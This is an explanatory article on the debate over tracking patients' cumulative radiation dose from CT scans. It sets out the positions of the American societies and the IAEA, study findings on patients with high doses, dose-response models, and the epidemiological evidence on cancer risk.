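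A more serious problem is that, according to the FAQ, no standard exists for calculating organ doses or effective dose from scanner readings, and experts don't agree on how accurate such calculations need to be. BIR also notes that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards for medical equipment, has no standard for this. Two hospitals could therefore calculate different totals for the same scans, so a 100 mSv threshold might flag a patient at one but not the other.

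UCSF Radiology's *Complexities in Using Effective Doses to Guide CT Scans* warns that a patient's total becomes less accurate with each procedure because the errors accumulate. Whether this is true depends on the kind of error. Suppose the estimate for each 9 mSv scan is typically wrong by 40%, or 3.6 mSv, and the errors are random. Over 20 scans many of them would cancel, leaving a typical error of about 16 mSv in a total of 180 mSv, or 9%. The error grows in millisieverts but shrinks as a percentage. But errors don't cancel if they all go in the same direction, as they will if the software assumes an average build and the patient is much larger.

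The societies worry about misuse of dose records at least as much as about inaccuracy. Mahesh fears that regulators or insurers will set arbitrary limits and deny care to patients who exceed them. In his contribution to Frush and colleagues, Sechopoulos suggests that an insurer could cite a dose record to insist on ultrasound, which is cheaper than CT, even when it is the wrong test. He adds that patients might become anxious about their totals and refuse a scan they need. Both describe what could happen, and neither names an insurer that has done it.

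Doctors who consider past dose could cause harm even without pressure from insurers. The FAQ lists drawbacks of other scans that they may overlook if they replace a CT simply to avoid radiation. MRI takes longer and may require sedation, and a metal implant can rule it out. Ultrasound depends on who is available to perform and read it. Larson also worries that staff will lower the dose for a patient who has had many scans, although the radiation needed for a clear image depends on the patient's body and the medical question.

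The evidence for this fear is disputed. Sechopoulos says research has shown that even doctors who understand the risk change their recommendations when they see a dose history. Brunger and Kendall say they could find no evidence that doctors with access to cumulative doses would withhold necessary scans, and they point out that the joint statement cites none.

Larson also objects to the cost of keeping a complete dose record, which would have to follow each patient between hospitals and across borders for decades. This would require a universal patient identifier, agreed technical definitions, permission to share data and continuous quality control. He argues that even then the record would not lower anyone's dose, because doses fall when radiologists, physicists and technologists in a particular hospital improve their own procedures. He would rather spend the money on those improvements.

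### Past images and past doses

None of these objections applies to a record of which scans a patient has had and what they showed. In the FAQ's example, a patient has a head CT at one hospital and goes to a second hospital the same day. If the first scan was technically adequate and doctors at the second hospital can see it, repeating it may bring little or no benefit. That gives them a good reason to cancel the new scan, and they would have the same reason if the first had used no radiation.

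The ICRP's advice on previous examinations could refer to their images or their dose, and the societies in effect choose the images. Larson accepts that a dose-tracking system could help a doctor who has no other way of knowing about earlier scans, but he regards this as an information-management problem that is better solved by giving the doctor the scans themselves. A doctor can't tell from a total of 180 mSv whether any of the 20 CTs showed the appendix.

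The societies don't want hospitals to stop recording doses. According to the FAQ, software that collects them can find scanner settings that need adjusting, compare hospitals and help set diagnostic reference levels. Researchers may also be able to link doses to later cancers. Sechopoulos would keep the data for these purposes in separate databases, so that a doctor ordering a scan doesn't see the patient's total dose. Brunger and Kendall describe the professional standard as non-disclosure. That fits Sechopoulos's proposal better than it fits the joint statement, which advises doctors not to use past doses in their decisions but doesn't tell hospitals to hide them.

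### What the argument depends on

Past dose cancels out only if risk rises in a straight line with dose. In Radiology Business' *Applications of Cumulative Dose Estimates*, Durand acknowledged that if the relationship were curved, a patient's hundredth scan could be riskier than the first, and cumulative dose information would then be very useful.

The doctor must also judge the benefit correctly. Suppose the 9 mSv scan lowers a patient's chance of death by 0.03 percentage points, but doctors believe it lowers it by 0.1. Each scan looks worthwhile against an added risk of 0.045 points, yet each does net harm of 0.015 points. After 20 scans the harm comes to 0.3 points, and a doctor who weighed only the next scan would never have seen a reason to stop. A high total dose might make someone ask whether all the scans were necessary, but it would be a crude signal, since a cancer patient who needed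 all 20 could have the same total.

The argument also assumes that the doctor is deciding about one scan. When a doctor plans five scans in advance, the patient hasn't yet received any of the radiation, so the doctor should weigh the risk of all five, 5 × a × d. Durand accepts the case for using chest CT more sparingly in people with cystic fibrosis, who may need imaging throughout their lives. He would have doctors act on the diagnosis, which is already in the medical record, rather than on cumulative dose, which becomes high only after the patient has had the scans.

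A patient's total risk still grows with every scan. Brunger and Kendall compare this with driving to work. No single journey is more dangerous than the one before, but someone who drives every day for 40 years has a much higher chance of a crash at some point than someone who drives once. They agree that using a cumulative dose to decide on a future scan would be like banning a person from driving after a certain number of kilometres. But they object that emphasizing that scans are independent events draws attention away from the accumulated risk, which they think patients should be able to discuss with their doctors.

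The AAPM FAQ acknowledges that an individual's risks "accumulate over time" when it explains why radiation workers have dose limits and patients don't. Under the linear model, a worker's next millisievert adds the same risk whether the worker has received 1 mSv this year or 49. If this were enough to rule out cumulative limits, it would rule them out for workers too. The main reason the FAQ gives for treating patients differently is that workers get no medical benefit from their exposure.

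## The case for tracking patients' cumulative dose

The organisations that want hospitals to track patients' cumulative dose accept that patients should be exempt from dose limits. But they want doctors to know how much radiation a patient has had from imaging and to consider the total when planning more. The IAEA leads this side of the dispute, and its 2021 call for action prompted the American societies' joint statement.

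### The IAEA's call for action

By the late 2010s, many hospitals had software that collected doses from scanners automatically, so researchers could add up a patient's doses without searching records by hand. They found more patients with high totals than earlier studies had suggested. The IAEA discussed these findings at meetings in March 2019 and October 2020, which led to its *Joint Position Statement and Call for Action for Strengthening Radiation Protection* (2021).

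Eight other organisations joined the statement. They represent radiologists, medical physicists, radiographers, European radiation regulators, equipment manufacturers and the Image Gently Alliance, which promotes lower doses for children. The World Health Organization (WHO) collaborated on the text. Together they call for nine actions:

- Find out how often patients around the world have recurrent imaging, and how much radiation they receive.
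- Identify the conditions in which recurrent imaging is likely to lead to high cumulative doses.
- Develop imaging strategies for those conditions, with ultrasound or MRI where appropriate.
- Justify the entire series of procedures for a patient.
- Monitor each patient's exposure history, using software linked to health records.
- Reduce doses further through better equipment.
- Adapt scanning protocols to the patient's size, age and clinical problem.
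- Improve health professionals' training in radiation protection.
- Improve communication about benefits and risks.

None of these is a cap on cumulative dose. Like the American societies, the organisations fear that people will decline justified scans "solely because of a perceived or potential radiation risk", and they want better information for doctors and patients to prevent this.

The disagreement is mainly about the actions on justifying a series of scans and monitoring exposure history. When doctors can reasonably foresee a series, the IAEA and its partners want them to weigh its cumulative benefits and risks before choosing the procedures. They also want dose information from earlier imaging to be available "insofar as possible and reasonable". The sunk-cost argument is an objection only to using the earlier dose.

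IAEA guidance had already encouraged some use of dose records. *Radiation protection perspective to recurrent medical imaging* (Vassileva and Holmberg, 2021), a review by two IAEA staff members, reports that the agency's 2018 safety guide on medical uses of radiation recommends making earlier images and reports available to doctors. The guide also recommends that doctors use individual exposure records, if available, to help them decide. Unlike the ICRP's advice on previous examinations, it explicitly covers both images and doses.

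### Justifying a whole series

A doctor who expects to order several scans has to choose a schedule, and judging each scan separately won't always produce the best schedule. Suppose a patient has finished treatment for a cancer that might return. Doctors could scan at three months, at six months or both, and each 10 mSv CT adds about 0.05 percentage points to the patient's risk of fatal cancer. The benefits in the table are invented, but they reflect that a scan is usually worth less when another is done around the same time.

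| Schedule | Reduction in risk of death from relapse (percentage points) | Risk added by radiation (percentage points) | Net benefit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months only | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Six months only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A doctor who considers only the three-month scan will approve it, because 0.08 is greater than 0.05. At six months, another scan would add only 0.04 points of benefit, so the doctor will refuse it. The arithmetic is correct in both decisions, but the patient gets a net benefit of 0.03 points, when waiting until six months would have given 0.05. The doctor could have avoided this by comparing the schedules at the start.

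This calculation doesn't include the patient's past dose, so someone who accepts the sunk-cost argument can still agree that doctors should add up the doses of a planned series.

Doctors can often foresee such a series from the diagnosis. In the studies that Vassileva and Holmberg reviewed, 16% of patients on haemodialysis accumulated at least 100 mSv within three years. Among patients who had an aortic aneurysm repaired from inside the vessel, 93% had passed 100 mSv after an average of about two years. Lung transplant patients averaged 138 mSv over six and a half years.

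Planning is especially useful when another kind of scan could answer the same question. Patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, are often young, and most of their imaging dose comes from CT. Ultrasound and MRI could replace some of those scans. In one study of people with kidney stones, about 17% received at least 50 mSv in the first year, but doses fell in the second year as doctors used more ultrasound.

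### How many patients reach 100 mSv

Most researchers count the patients whose cumulative effective dose reaches 100 mSv. The evidence of increased cancer risk is stronger above this level, and the ICRP describes the risk there as "moderate" rather than "low". The counts show how common high totals are, but they don't divide patients into safe and unsafe groups.

The largest of these studies, by Rehani and colleagues in 2020, covered about 2.5 million CT patients in the United States and Europe and found that 1.33% had reached 100 mSv. *Cumulative effective dose from recurrent CT examinations in Europe* (Frija, Damilakis and colleagues, 2021) reported a lower share, 0.5%, from a European Society of Radiology survey. The most recent large study, *European multicenter study on recurrent imaging practice in computed tomography* (Brambilla, Vassileva and colleagues, 2026), put the average share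 over three years at 2.9%. The table includes two other studies from the review by Vassileva and Holmberg, one coordinated by the IAEA and one from France's radiation protection institute. All five count doses from CT only.

| Study | Patients in the denominator | Period | Share with at least 100 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehani and colleagues | 2,504,585 CT patients at four institutions with 324 hospitals | 1 to 5 years | 1.33% (0.64% to 3.4% by institution) |
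| IAEA-coordinated study | 702,205 CT patients at 20 hospitals in 20 countries | 0.4 to 6.1 years | 0.65% (0% to 5% by hospital) |
| Frija and colleagues | 1,218,429 CT patients at 18 centres | 4 years | 0.5% (0% to 2.72% by centre) |
| French national sample | 319,187 patients with at least one examination | 1, 3 and 6 years | 0.49%, 1.44% and 2.25% |
| Brambilla and colleagues | 711,749 adults who had a CT in 2023, at 31 facilities in 18 countries | 3 years | 2.9% (0% to 8.6% by facility) |

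The share of patients above 100 mSv depends heavily on how long a period the study covers. In the French sample, it nearly tripled between one year and three. The 1.33% average from Rehani and colleagues combines 13 months of records from one institution with five years from two others, so it is neither an annual nor a five-year rate.

The European survey also had a poor response. The society invited 605 health professionals and received 85 replies, but only 18 centres supplied a count of high-dose patients. The society didn't check how those centres calculated effective dose. Brambilla and colleagues had every facility use the same conversion factors, which makes their comparison between hospitals more reliable. But their facilities had volunteered and had strong quality control. Each facility could also track only the doses it gave itself, so a patient who had 60 mSv at each of two hospitals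 would not appear in the count.

Vassileva and Holmberg cite an estimate that about 900,000 patients a year worldwide accumulate more than 100 mSv. The estimate applies a rate from the lower end of those found in studies to the whole world, although data from low- and middle-income countries are scarce.

### Why incidence and prevalence differ

The 2.9% average from Brambilla and colleagues doesn't mean that high doses have become twice as common since the study by Rehani and colleagues. Using the more common measure, prevalence, the same 31 facilities averaged only 1.3%. Prevalence here is:

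P = patients with at least 100 mSv in 2022–2024 ÷ all patients scanned in 2022–2024

Brambilla and colleagues prefer what they call cumulative incidence:

I = patients scanned in 2023 who had at least 100 mSv in 2022–2024 ÷ all patients scanned in 2023

For example, suppose a hospital scans a different 1,000 people once in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, plus 100 people with long-term illnesses in all three years. Of those 100, 30 reach 100 mSv. The prevalence is 30 out of the 3,100 people scanned over the three years, or about 1%. The incidence is 30 out of the 1,100 people scanned each year, or 2.7%, although both figures count the same 30 people.

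The researchers argue that prevalence is misleading because the hospital hasn't observed everyone in the denominator for the same length of time. Someone who has a first scan in December 2024 counts as a low-dose patient, even if many more scans follow in 2025. This is a good reason to avoid prevalence when estimating how much radiation patients build up over time.

But choosing everyone scanned in 2023 also makes frequent patients a larger share of the group. In the example, the group includes all the long-term patients but only a third of the people who had a single scan. The 2.9% figure is therefore a fair estimate for people who had a CT in a given year, but too high for everyone scanned in the past three years. The 1.3% figure is better for comparison with the earlier studies, most of which also counted everyone scanned during the period.

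### Recurrent exposure reference levels

At one large university hospital in the 2026 study, no patient scanned in 2023 reached 100 mSv over three years, while 8.6% did at another. The hospitals differed much less in the average number of CT examinations per patient over the three years, which was 1.6 at the first and 2.2 at the second. Brambilla and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they suggest that the hospitals examine their protocols for repeated scans.

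A recurrent exposure reference level helps identify hospitals that should review their practice. It adapts the diagnostic reference level, which covers one type of examination, to the total dose that patients receive in a year. Each hospital adds up every CT patient's effective dose for the year and finds the third quartile, the value that three-quarters of its patients don't exceed. The reference level is the third quartile of these values across many hospitals. For the 31 European facilities, it was 17.6 mSv. A hospital whose own third quartile is higher would review its practice.

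The third quartile is useful because it closely tracks the share of patients with very high doses. In the 2026 study, the best-fitting line was:

yearly share above 100 mSv (%) = 0.095 × third quartile (mSv) − 0.90

At 17.6 mSv, the formula predicts that about 0.8% of a hospital's CT patients will reach 100 mSv in a single year, compared with only 0.05% at 10 mSv. The formula explained 72% of the variation between facilities.

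A high value doesn't prove bad practice. A hospital may exceed the level because its staff scan the same region several times in one examination, or because it is a cancer centre whose patients need more scans. The levels also differ a lot between groups of hospitals. Brambilla and colleagues list earlier values of 25.7 mSv for Slovakia and 34 mSv for nine facilities in Italy. The Italian study, *Optimisation of protection in the medical exposure* (2024), also led by Brambilla, found that the share of patients who reached 100 mSv in a year differed fiftyfold between centres.

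Other researchers apply a reference level to individual patients. *Recurrent CT imaging and strategies for patient radiation protection* (Jreije, Krynke and Gricienė, 2026) describes it as an alert for patients whose dose in a calendar year is unusually high. The alert prompts doctors to think carefully about further imaging but doesn't forbid it. At a hospital in Vilnius, the researchers set the level at 36 mSv, the 75th percentile among patients with recurrent scans. This isn't comparable with the 17.6 mSv figure because that one comes from all CT patients, including those scanned only once.

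The American societies' objections apply more to alerts about individual patients than to comparisons between hospitals, because a doctor who sees an alert may hesitate to order a necessary scan. Alerts would also be frequent, since by definition about a quarter of patients with recurrent scans will exceed the 75th percentile. In Vilnius, that would be around 2,300 people a year.

### What a high total can reveal

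A high total can be evidence of poor decisions even if it doesn't make the next scan more dangerous. A total of 200 mSv, for example, gives a reviewer a reason to examine the patient's whole imaging history. The reviewer might find follow-up scans that had stopped affecting treatment, or a protocol that used more radiation than the clinical question required.

The reviewer may instead find nothing wrong, and the few audits so far have found most high-dose patients' scans appropriate. The highest yearly total in Vilnius was 822 mSv, in a patient with severe inflammation of the pancreas. Complications made frequent CTs necessary, and the patient's weight increased the dose from each scan.

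Frija and colleagues would rather track the number of examinations, because they fear that doctors would come to treat 100 mSv as a constraint. That would avoid the uncertainties of effective dose, but it would miss many high-dose patients. Jreije and colleagues found that 68% of the patients who reached 100 mSv did so with fewer than five CTs, an average of at least 25 mSv per scan. In the 2026 European study, a facility's average number of scans per patient didn't predict its share of high-dose patients. A review based only on the number of scans would overlook hospitals that scan rarely but use a lot of radiation each time.

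Aaron Sodickson, a radiologist in Boston, thinks cumulative risk matters but should not be used to decide on individual scans. In 2009 he and his colleagues published one of the first large studies of recurrent CT, which covered 31,462 patients and up to 22 years of records. They found that 15% had accumulated at least 100 mSv. According to Brunger and Kendall's summary of his later position, he considers it wrong to weigh the risk of all a patient's scans against the benefit of the next one, because this makes doctors too reluctant to scan. He also considers it wrong to dismiss the risk that each new scan adds. He proposes looking for groups of patients who have many scans and reducing unnecessary radiation across the group.

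A hospital that followed this approach might review how it images everyone with kidney stones. It could scan them less often, replace some CTs with ultrasound or use a low-dose protocol. Each change would reduce patients' cumulative doses without requiring an alert at 100 mSv, which would come only after the patient had received the radiation.

### Patients with cancer

One reply to the IAEA is that most patients with high doses already have cancer and may not live long enough to develop another from radiation. For someone with a few years to live, the risk from a scan may be close to zero, while the scan may show whether a treatment is working. Frija and colleagues warn against alarming cancer patients for this reason. They add that trials of new drugs often require CTs on a set schedule that doctors have little freedom to change.

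The share of high-dose patients who have cancer varies widely between studies. In the European survey, centres reported diagnoses for 3,405 high-dose adults, of whom 58% had cancer, 21% were scanned after injuries and 14% had chronic diseases. Vano and colleagues put the share with cancer at 80%. In Vilnius, cancer was the reason for scanning only 38% of the patients above 200 mSv. These differences partly reflect the kinds of patients each hospital treats.

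A cancer diagnosis also doesn't always mean a short life. Many people with lymphoma are young and will recover, so they have decades in which a second cancer could develop. In one study of 78 children with lymphoma, included in the review by Vassileva and Holmberg, 27% received more than 100 mSv. Such children are a tiny part of the total, and the European survey found no child above 100 mSv at the 14 centres that answered the question.

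Vassileva and Holmberg estimate that about one in five high-dose patients is under 50. Of 900,000 high-dose patients a year, that is 180,000 people. If each received 100 mSv and had a normal life expectancy, the ICRP's rounded estimate of 5% per sievert would imply about 900 eventual cancer deaths in each year's group. The true number could be lower because some patients are very ill, or higher because younger people are more sensitive and many receive more than 100 mSv.

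The reply therefore shows that the total number of high-dose patients exaggerates the harm, but the risk still matters for a sizeable group of them. The IAEA and its partners make a similar distinction in their statement, which gives priority to patients with a longer life expectancy. A young person with Crohn's disease would get attention before an older person with advanced cancer, even if the older person had the higher dose.

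### The patient's right to know

Patients might have a right to know their total dose even if it should never affect the decision to scan. Armin Ansari, a radiation specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, argues this in the expert panel by Frush and colleagues. He considers dose a relevant part of a person's health record. Reporting it would show patients that someone is accountable for the radiation they receive, and would help them choose between hospitals. It might also reveal whether some communities receive worse care.

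Ansari wants each figure to come with a benchmark, much as a blood test result comes with a normal range. This would work well for a single scan, because a patient could see if a chest CT gave twice the usual dose. It is harder for a cumulative total, since no range is normal for both a healthy person and someone recovering from a transplant. The total could instead come with a rough estimate of the cancer risk it adds, compared with the average person's risk.

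Brunger and Kendall argue that the difficulty of explaining radiation risk does not justify withholding that information from patients. They point out that hospital staff who work with radiation receive regular reports on their own doses, but patients do not. In their proposal, radiologists would help interpret the risk, and the referring doctor, rather than a computer or an insurer, would still decide whether to order the scan after discussing it with the patient.

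Sechopoulos's worry that patients will refuse scans they need applies to this proposal too, and a good explanation may not always prevent such refusals. But patients can already refuse a scan for any reason, and a hospital that has the cumulative dose figure would need a strong reason to withhold it from a patient who asks. The case for showing the total to patients who haven't asked is weaker, because some may find it distressing and have no use for it.

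In the same expert panel paper, Jenia Vassileva of the IAEA says most patients and referring doctors surveyed in several countries thought an exposure history would inform decisions. Their opinion supports giving them access to that history but doesn't show that they would interpret the total correctly. Vassileva adds that linking organ doses to health records could help researchers measure the effects of low doses directly.

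### From the 2023 panel to Bonn+

In February 2023 the IAEA brought experts from both sides together to compare the two 2021 statements and try to reconcile them. *Recurrent medical imaging exposures for the care of patients* (Frush and colleagues, 2024) came out of that meeting. Its authors include Vassileva, Brambilla and Rehani, as well as Mahadevappa Mahesh, a critic of cumulative effective dose. They acknowledge that the two statements caused confusion, and their recommendations give weight to the patient's role in decisions and to the relationship between patient and doctor.

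Both sides reject dose limits for patients and want doctors to use the results of earlier imaging. They also agree that hospitals should record doses to improve their practice, and that a patient should not miss a justified scan because of radiation. Vassileva says the decision to scan should depend primarily on the benefit and risk of that examination. She thinks the patient's dose history can add to this judgment, whereas the American societies say it should play no part.

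Swiss experts have since sided with the Americans. In October 2024, a working group of Swiss medical physicists proposed endorsing the AAPM's position. In response, the medical subcommittee of Switzerland's Federal Commission on Radiological Protection, or KSR (2025), supported recording patients' doses but advised doctors to decide on diagnostic scans without considering past exposure. The question had become more practical because many cantons had introduced electronic patient files that can include cumulative dose.

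The physicists weaken their case by writing that patients with high cumulative doses "are not in higher risks" than patients with low ones. Under the linear model they use, past dose doesn't raise the risk from the next scan, but it does add to the total risk. The KSR subcommittee makes this distinction. The physicists also accept that information about high exposures is useful for designing imaging strategies for patients who need recurrent scans. Their position is therefore compatible with the IAEA's idea of planning a series of scans, although they reject using past dose to justify the next one.

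The IAEA took up patient protection again at a conference in Vienna from 8 to 12 December 2025, which WHO's *Global experts convene in Vienna to discuss radiation protection in medicine* (2025) announced as a co-sponsored event. More than 650 people from over 120 countries attended, according to the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology's *Report from IAEA Radiation Protection in Medicine*. They reviewed the Bonn Call for Action, a set of priorities that the IAEA and WHO issued after a 2012 conference. They concluded that its actions were still valid but needed updating, and endorsed a new version called Bonn+.

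ESTRO expected the new text within 12 to 18 months, which would be between December 2026 and June 2027. Its list of themes for Bonn+ includes a more individual approach to patients, better discussion of benefits and risks, and the safe use of artificial intelligence. Cumulative dose is not on the list, although the first two themes could cover it. The conference did not settle whether a doctor ordering a scan should take the patient's past dose into account.

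## Whether earlier dose makes the next exposure more harmful

The linear no-threshold model implies that CT causes cancer and that a patient's earlier dose doesn't make the next scan more dangerous. These claims need separate evidence, and either could be wrong. If risk begins only above some total dose, a patient's twentieth scan may be harmful even if the first was harmless.

Even if every CT scan carried the same risk, children who had many scans would develop more cancer than children who had few, because the risks add up. A higher cancer rate in children who had more scans is evidence that CT causes cancer, but to conclude that later scans are more harmful, researchers would need to find that risk rises faster than dose.

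### Marginal risk under three curves

The risk a scan adds is the patient's total risk after it minus the total risk before it. If R(D) is the risk at a cumulative dose D, and the next scan gives a dose d, the marginal risk is:

M = R(D + d) − R(D)

In the linear model R(D) is aD and the past dose cancels out, as it did for the two patients with suspected appendicitis. A linear-quadratic model adds a term that grows with the square of the dose:

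R(D) = aD + bD²

M = ad + bd² + 2bDd

Only the last term contains the past dose. Let a be the ICRP's 0.05 per sievert, and let b be 0.05 per sievert squared, a value chosen for illustration. For a 10 mSv scan after 180 mSv, the last term is 2 × 0.05 × 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.00018, or 0.018 percentage points.

In a threshold model, risk is zero up to some dose and then rises in proportion to the excess. The table uses the same slope of 5% per sievert and two possible thresholds.

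| Dose-response curve | Risk added by 10 mSv after 0 mSv | Risk added by 10 mSv after 180 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Linear-quadratic | 0.0505% | 0.0685% |
| Threshold at 100 mSv | 0% | 0.05% |
| Threshold at 200 mSv | 0% | 0% |

On the linear-quadratic curve, the scan is 36% more dangerous for the patient who has already had 180 mSv, an extra risk of about 1 in 5,600. This would change the decision only if the scan's expected benefit fell between 0.0505% and 0.0685%, and doctors can rarely estimate a benefit that precisely. The difference is also much smaller than the threefold uncertainty in the risk estimate.

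If a threshold applies to lifetime dose, past dose can matter far more. With a threshold of 100 mSv, the scan is harmless for the patient whose total stays below it and carries the full linear risk for the patient who has already passed it. A doctor would therefore need the running total to know whether the next scan was safe. Yet people who doubt that low doses cause cancer often favour a threshold and also tend to dismiss tracking cumulative dose.

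### Repair between scans

These calculations treat the 180 mSv as a single dose received just before the next scan. For the linear-quadratic curve, that probably exaggerates the effect of past dose. Radiation crosses a cell along narrow tracks, and a single track can break both strands of the DNA. The number of these breaks rises in proportion to dose, which gives the linear term. The quadratic term is usually attributed to two tracks causing separate breaks close together, after which the cell joins the wrong ends. The chance of two nearby breaks rises with the square of the dose.

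Two breaks can combine only if both are open at the same time, and cells repair most breaks within hours. If a patient's scans are weeks apart and repair is complete, each 10 mSv scan adds 0.0505%, however many came before. Eighteen scans would add 0.909%, compared with 1.062% for a single 180 mSv dose.

Even with repair, an earlier scan could make a later one more harmful. Two scans on the same day could still interact, and cells sometimes repair a DNA break wrongly, leaving a mutation that lasts for decades. Since a cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous, a later scan could add one to a cell that an earlier scan had already altered. AAPM's claim that no such mechanism is known is a little too strong, because this one is at least conceivable. But most mutations come from ageing and other ordinary causes, so at CT doses a cell damaged by one scan is much more likely to get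 its next mutation from those causes than from another scan.

If doses below a threshold are harmless because cells repair the damage completely, no damage from earlier scans would remain at the next one. Twenty CTs of 9 mSv, months apart, would then all be harmless, although they add up to 180 mSv. A threshold would justify counting past dose only if earlier scans reduced the dose the patient could next receive without harm.

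### What the large studies found

Laboratory work can't settle how large these effects are in people, so researchers compare cancer rates across groups with different doses. *Risk of hematological malignancies from CT radiation exposure in children* (Bosch de Basea, Thierry-Chef and colleagues, 2023) reports on EPI-CT, a European study that followed people in nine countries who had a CT before the age of 22. Researchers estimated each person's dose to the bone marrow, where blood cells form, and used cancer registries to find later leukaemias, lymphomas and related diseases. *Medical Imaging and Pediatric and Adolescent Hematologic Cancer Risk* (2025), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, covered children from six US health systems and Ontario, including many who had no imaging.

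The third large study covers adults, but they were workers rather than patients. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023), part of the INWORKS project, compared the badge readings of nuclear workers in France, the UK and the US with their causes of death.

| Study | People analysed | Average dose | Cancers counted | Increase in cancer rate per 100 mGy |
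|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch de Basea and colleagues | 876,771 scanned before age 22 | 15.6 mGy | 790 blood cancers | 196% (110% to 312%) |
| *Medical Imaging and Pediatric and Adolescent Hematologic Cancer Risk* | 3,724,623 children | 14.0 mGy among those with at least 1 mGy | 2,961 blood cancers | 254% (170% to 351%) |
| Richardson and colleagues | 309,932 nuclear workers | 20.9 mGy among those with any dose | 28,089 deaths from solid cancers | 5.2% (2.7% to 7.7%) |

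The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the children and 90% intervals for the workers. The percentages for children are large partly because blood cancers are rare in young people. Bosch de Basea and colleagues estimate that a typical CT today, which gives the marrow about 8 mGy, raises the risk by 16%. That means about 1.4 extra cases over the next 12 years for every 10,000 children scanned. In the North American study, children who accumulated at least 30 mGy (57 mGy on average) had about 26 extra cases per 10,000 by age 21.

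### Children's illnesses as an alternative explanation

Some children get CT scans because of a condition that also raises their risk of cancer, a problem called confounding by indication. Others may be scanned because of the first symptoms of an undiagnosed cancer, in which case the cancer causes the radiation exposure.

EPI-CT had no information on why each child had a scan. To reduce the second problem, the researchers left out everyone with less than two years of follow-up. When they reran the analysis without any dose from the five years before a diagnosis, the increase per 100 mGy fell from 196% to 106%, but the confidence interval still excluded zero. Checks in several national groups, some using medical records, suggested that confounding was unlikely for leukaemia. This is less certain for lymphoma, because children with immune deficiencies are more prone to the disease and may have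 more scans.

Two other results in EPI-CT are puzzling. The estimated risk per unit of dose was twice as high in the UK as in the other countries combined. The researchers think this may be partly because doses in British hospitals were underestimated. The risk per unit of dose also rose with age at the time of the scan, whereas among atomic bomb survivors it fell with age at exposure. The researchers suspect that the rise is an artefact of the short follow-up, which averaged 7.8 years.

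The North American study compared exposed children with unexposed children, and the two groups may have differed in health. Children with a marrow dose of only 1 to 5 mGy had a 41% higher risk of blood cancer than unexposed children. At the study's own slope of 254% per 100 mGy, the increase at 3 mGy would be only about 8%. The gap could mean that very low doses are unusually harmful, but it's at least as plausible that children who need imaging are less healthy than those who don't. The main analysis also excluded only the dose received in the six months before a diagnosis, whereas excluding five years almost halved the European estimate.

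Illness is less likely to explain the whole trend, because it would have to be more common, or more strongly linked to cancer, at each higher dose in health systems on two continents. Given both studies, CT in childhood probably causes some blood cancers, but the effect could be much smaller than the published estimates.

Neither study suggests that later scans are more harmful than earlier ones. In EPI-CT, the slope of risk against dose steepened to 317% per 100 mGy when the researchers left out the 1% of people with the highest doses. If risk rose faster at high cumulative doses, leaving them out should have made the slope shallower. For the North American study, *Study Assesses Cancers in Children Exposed to Medical Imaging*, a university news article (Fernandez, 2025), reports that children with one or two head CTs had 1.8 times the usual risk and those with more had 3.5 times. The excess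 risk was therefore about three times as large in the second group. If that group also received about three times the dose, the excess risk rose in proportion to dose rather than accelerating.

### Nuclear workers and the test for curvature

Nuclear workers, like adults who have many scans, receive radiation in small amounts over years. The INWORKS study followed nuclear workers for an average of almost 35 years. Their rate of death from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, so a worker who received 10 mGy would have a rate about 0.5% higher than one who received none.

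Richardson and colleagues checked for an upward curve by adding a term for the square of cumulative dose. The best fit curved slightly downwards, though the evidence for any curve was weak (P = 0.11). A downward curve would mean that the next dose adds less risk for someone who has already received a high dose. Among workers with up to 100 mGy, the slope was about twice as steep as in the whole group, and over the range up to 200 mGy a straight line fitted well.

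INWORKS is the most direct evidence on whether past dose makes the next exposure worse. It counts against a strong upward curve, but it can't exclude a weak one. Even without repair, the linear-quadratic curve in the first table puts the total risk at 180 mSv only 18% above the straight line. A difference that small could easily go unnoticed, because the confidence interval for the workers' slope extends nearly 50% in each direction.

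Smoking is the most obvious alternative explanation for the association, and the researchers could examine it only indirectly. When they left out lung cancer, the increase per gray fell slightly, to 46%. They also found no clear link between dose and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause, although the estimate was imprecise. Leaving out any one of the three countries changed the size of the association but did not remove it.

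Comparing INWORKS with the atomic bomb survivors can help show whether spreading out a dose makes it safer. CNSC's *INWORKS*, a summary by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, puts the increase in solid cancer deaths at 44% per gray among the survivors, who received their dose in an instant. The workers' increase was no lower, at 52%. Time for repair seems to have made little difference, as expected if the linear term causes most of the risk. A patient's earlier scans would then have little effect on the harm from the next one, even without repair, because there is hardly any quadratic term.

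The same comparison suggests that the ICRP's estimate of 5% per sievert may be too low, since the commission halves the survivors' risk before applying it to small doses. By a crude conversion, a 5.2% increase in the average 23% chance of dying from cancer is about 1.2 percentage points per 100 mGy, compared with 0.5 under the ICRP's estimate. A higher slope would make every scan riskier, but it would not make the risk added by a scan depend on past dose.

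### The projection of 103,000 cancers

No comparable study exists for adults who have CTs, although adults have about 97% of the scans in the United States. Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, modeled the cancer risk instead. They started with the 93 million CTs that Americans had in 2023 and estimated doses to 18 organs from a sample of about 121,000 scans. After excluding scans in the last year of life, they applied risk estimates that come mainly from the atomic bomb survivors.

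The result was about 103,000 future cancers, or roughly one for every 900 scans. Adults account for 93,000 of them. The risk per scan is highest in infancy, at about 20 cancers per 1,000 scans in girls under one, compared with 2 per 1,000 at ages 15 to 17. If the use of CT and the number of cancer diagnoses stayed the same, CT could eventually account for about 5% of new cancers each year.

This projection applies the linear model to a very large number of scans, so it can't be evidence that the model is right, though news reports can make it sound like a count of cancers. The published uncertainty range of 96,400 to 109,500 covers several inputs to the model, such as organ doses and how well Japanese data apply to Americans, but it doesn't cover the possibility of a threshold. Varying the doses by 20% widens the range to between 80,000 and 127,000. The researchers acknowledge that patients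 who need CT may die sooner than average, which would lower the true figure. They also divided the estimated risk from low doses by 1.5, but say several reviews support no reduction, which would raise the estimate.

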